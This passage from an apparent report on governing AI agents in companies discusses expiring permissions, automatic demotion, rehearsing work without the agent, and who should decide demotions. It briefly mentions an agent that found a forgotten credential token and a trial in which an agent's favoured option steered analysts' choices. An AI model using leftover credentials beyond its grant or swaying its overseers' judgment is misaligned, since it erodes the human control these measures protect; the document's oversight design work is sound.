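Users can come to renew permissions as automatically as they approve them. If they renewed 97% of permissions each month, the rate at which they now approve prompts, 69% would still be in force after a year. Users who renewed without reading might also cancel useful permissions and keep dangerous ones. Someone with forty rules would have to answer forty questions a month.

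Expiring permissions would work better with fewer renewal prompts. If the agent has not used a permission for thirty days, software can remove it without asking, inconveniencing almost no one. That would remove forgotten credentials like the token that PocketOS's agent found, provided no other program was using it. For permissions in regular use, the company could set short terms only for dangerous ones, such as deploying, and show the agent's errors since the last renewal in each prompt.

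Expiry does little about dependence. A company that needs the agent every day will renew its permissions every time.

### Automatic demotion

Several published schemes, including *The Digital Apprentice*, let software demote an agent but require a human to promote it. Automatic demotion spares managers the awkwardness of reversing an earlier decision. It also works at night and does not depend on anyone noticing a pattern across forty sessions.

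A manager who needs the agent's output can still restore the permission the morning after a demotion, or raise the threshold that triggered it. A company can limit this by requiring a written reason for each restoration and a second person's agreement to any change in the threshold. Tracking how many permissions are restored within a day would also help, since a high number means either that the rule is too sensitive or that people are overriding it.

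Automatic demotion can also do harm if nobody is ready to take over. A bank's fraud-screening agent might lose its permissions at 3 a.m. because of a faulty score, when no reviewer is available to replace it. For work like this, the company needs a working fallback before it lets software withdraw permissions.

### Practising without the agent

A fallback reduces the cost of a false demotion, so the company can demote an agent on weaker evidence. Suppose leaving an unreliable agent in place would cost $200,000, and wrongly stopping a reliable one would cost $30,000 because work halts for two days. Under the rule for comparing the two errors, the company should demote the agent once the probability that it is unreliable exceeds 13%. If staff can take over smoothly and a false demotion costs only $5,000, the threshold falls to 2.4%.

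Rehearsing for an agent's withdrawal by having people do 20 hours of its work each month costs $1,600, or $38,400 over two years. If the company has to withdraw the agent once in that time, and practice prevents a stoppage that would have cost $50,000, the rehearsals pay for themselves. At one withdrawal every three years they do not, unless the stoppage would also harm customers. The rehearsals also help people keep their skills, so they are worth more than the savings from avoiding a stoppage.

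A cheaper fallback is a second agent that runs on another developer's model. It could take over within minutes if the first model had a fault that the second didn't share. However, the company would still depend on agents just as much, and its staff would get no practice.

The company can also reduce how much of an agent's work it would have to replace. JPMorganChase's *Securing agentic AI* recommends the strongest controls for agents that read untrusted material, have access to sensitive data and can act on outside systems. Lighter controls suit agents that only read within a confined area. An agent that loses only its ability to act on outside systems can still do much of its work, and staff need to take over only the final step.

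### Who decides

The person who decides whether to demote an agent should not have to meet a target that depends on the agent's output. If a manager has a goal like Amazon's for weekly use of AI tools, restricting an agent makes that goal harder to reach, and the manager may get no credit for preventing an outage.

A manager's exposure to the agent's advice also matters. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But a manager who works with an agent every day and reads the agent's own summary of an incident may be influenced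 in the same way, and would do better to start from the logs.

Bank examiners are more independent, since they have no output target and did not approve the agent's promotion, but they see a bank only occasionally. They can ask whether a kill switch exists, but they cannot make day-to-day decisions about whether a particular agent should stop approving loans. Someone inside the bank, such as a risk officer, has to make those decisions.

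A risk officer with no output target may make the opposite error and demote agents too readily, because another department bears the loss from a false demotion. The production manager tends to see the 400 hours of lost work, and the risk officer the possible $200,000 loss, while harm to customers may appear in neither budget. One workable arrangement is for the production manager to estimate the losses from stopping the agent and the risk officer to estimate the harm, including harm to customers. The risk officer then decides and records both estimates so the company can later check them against what happened.
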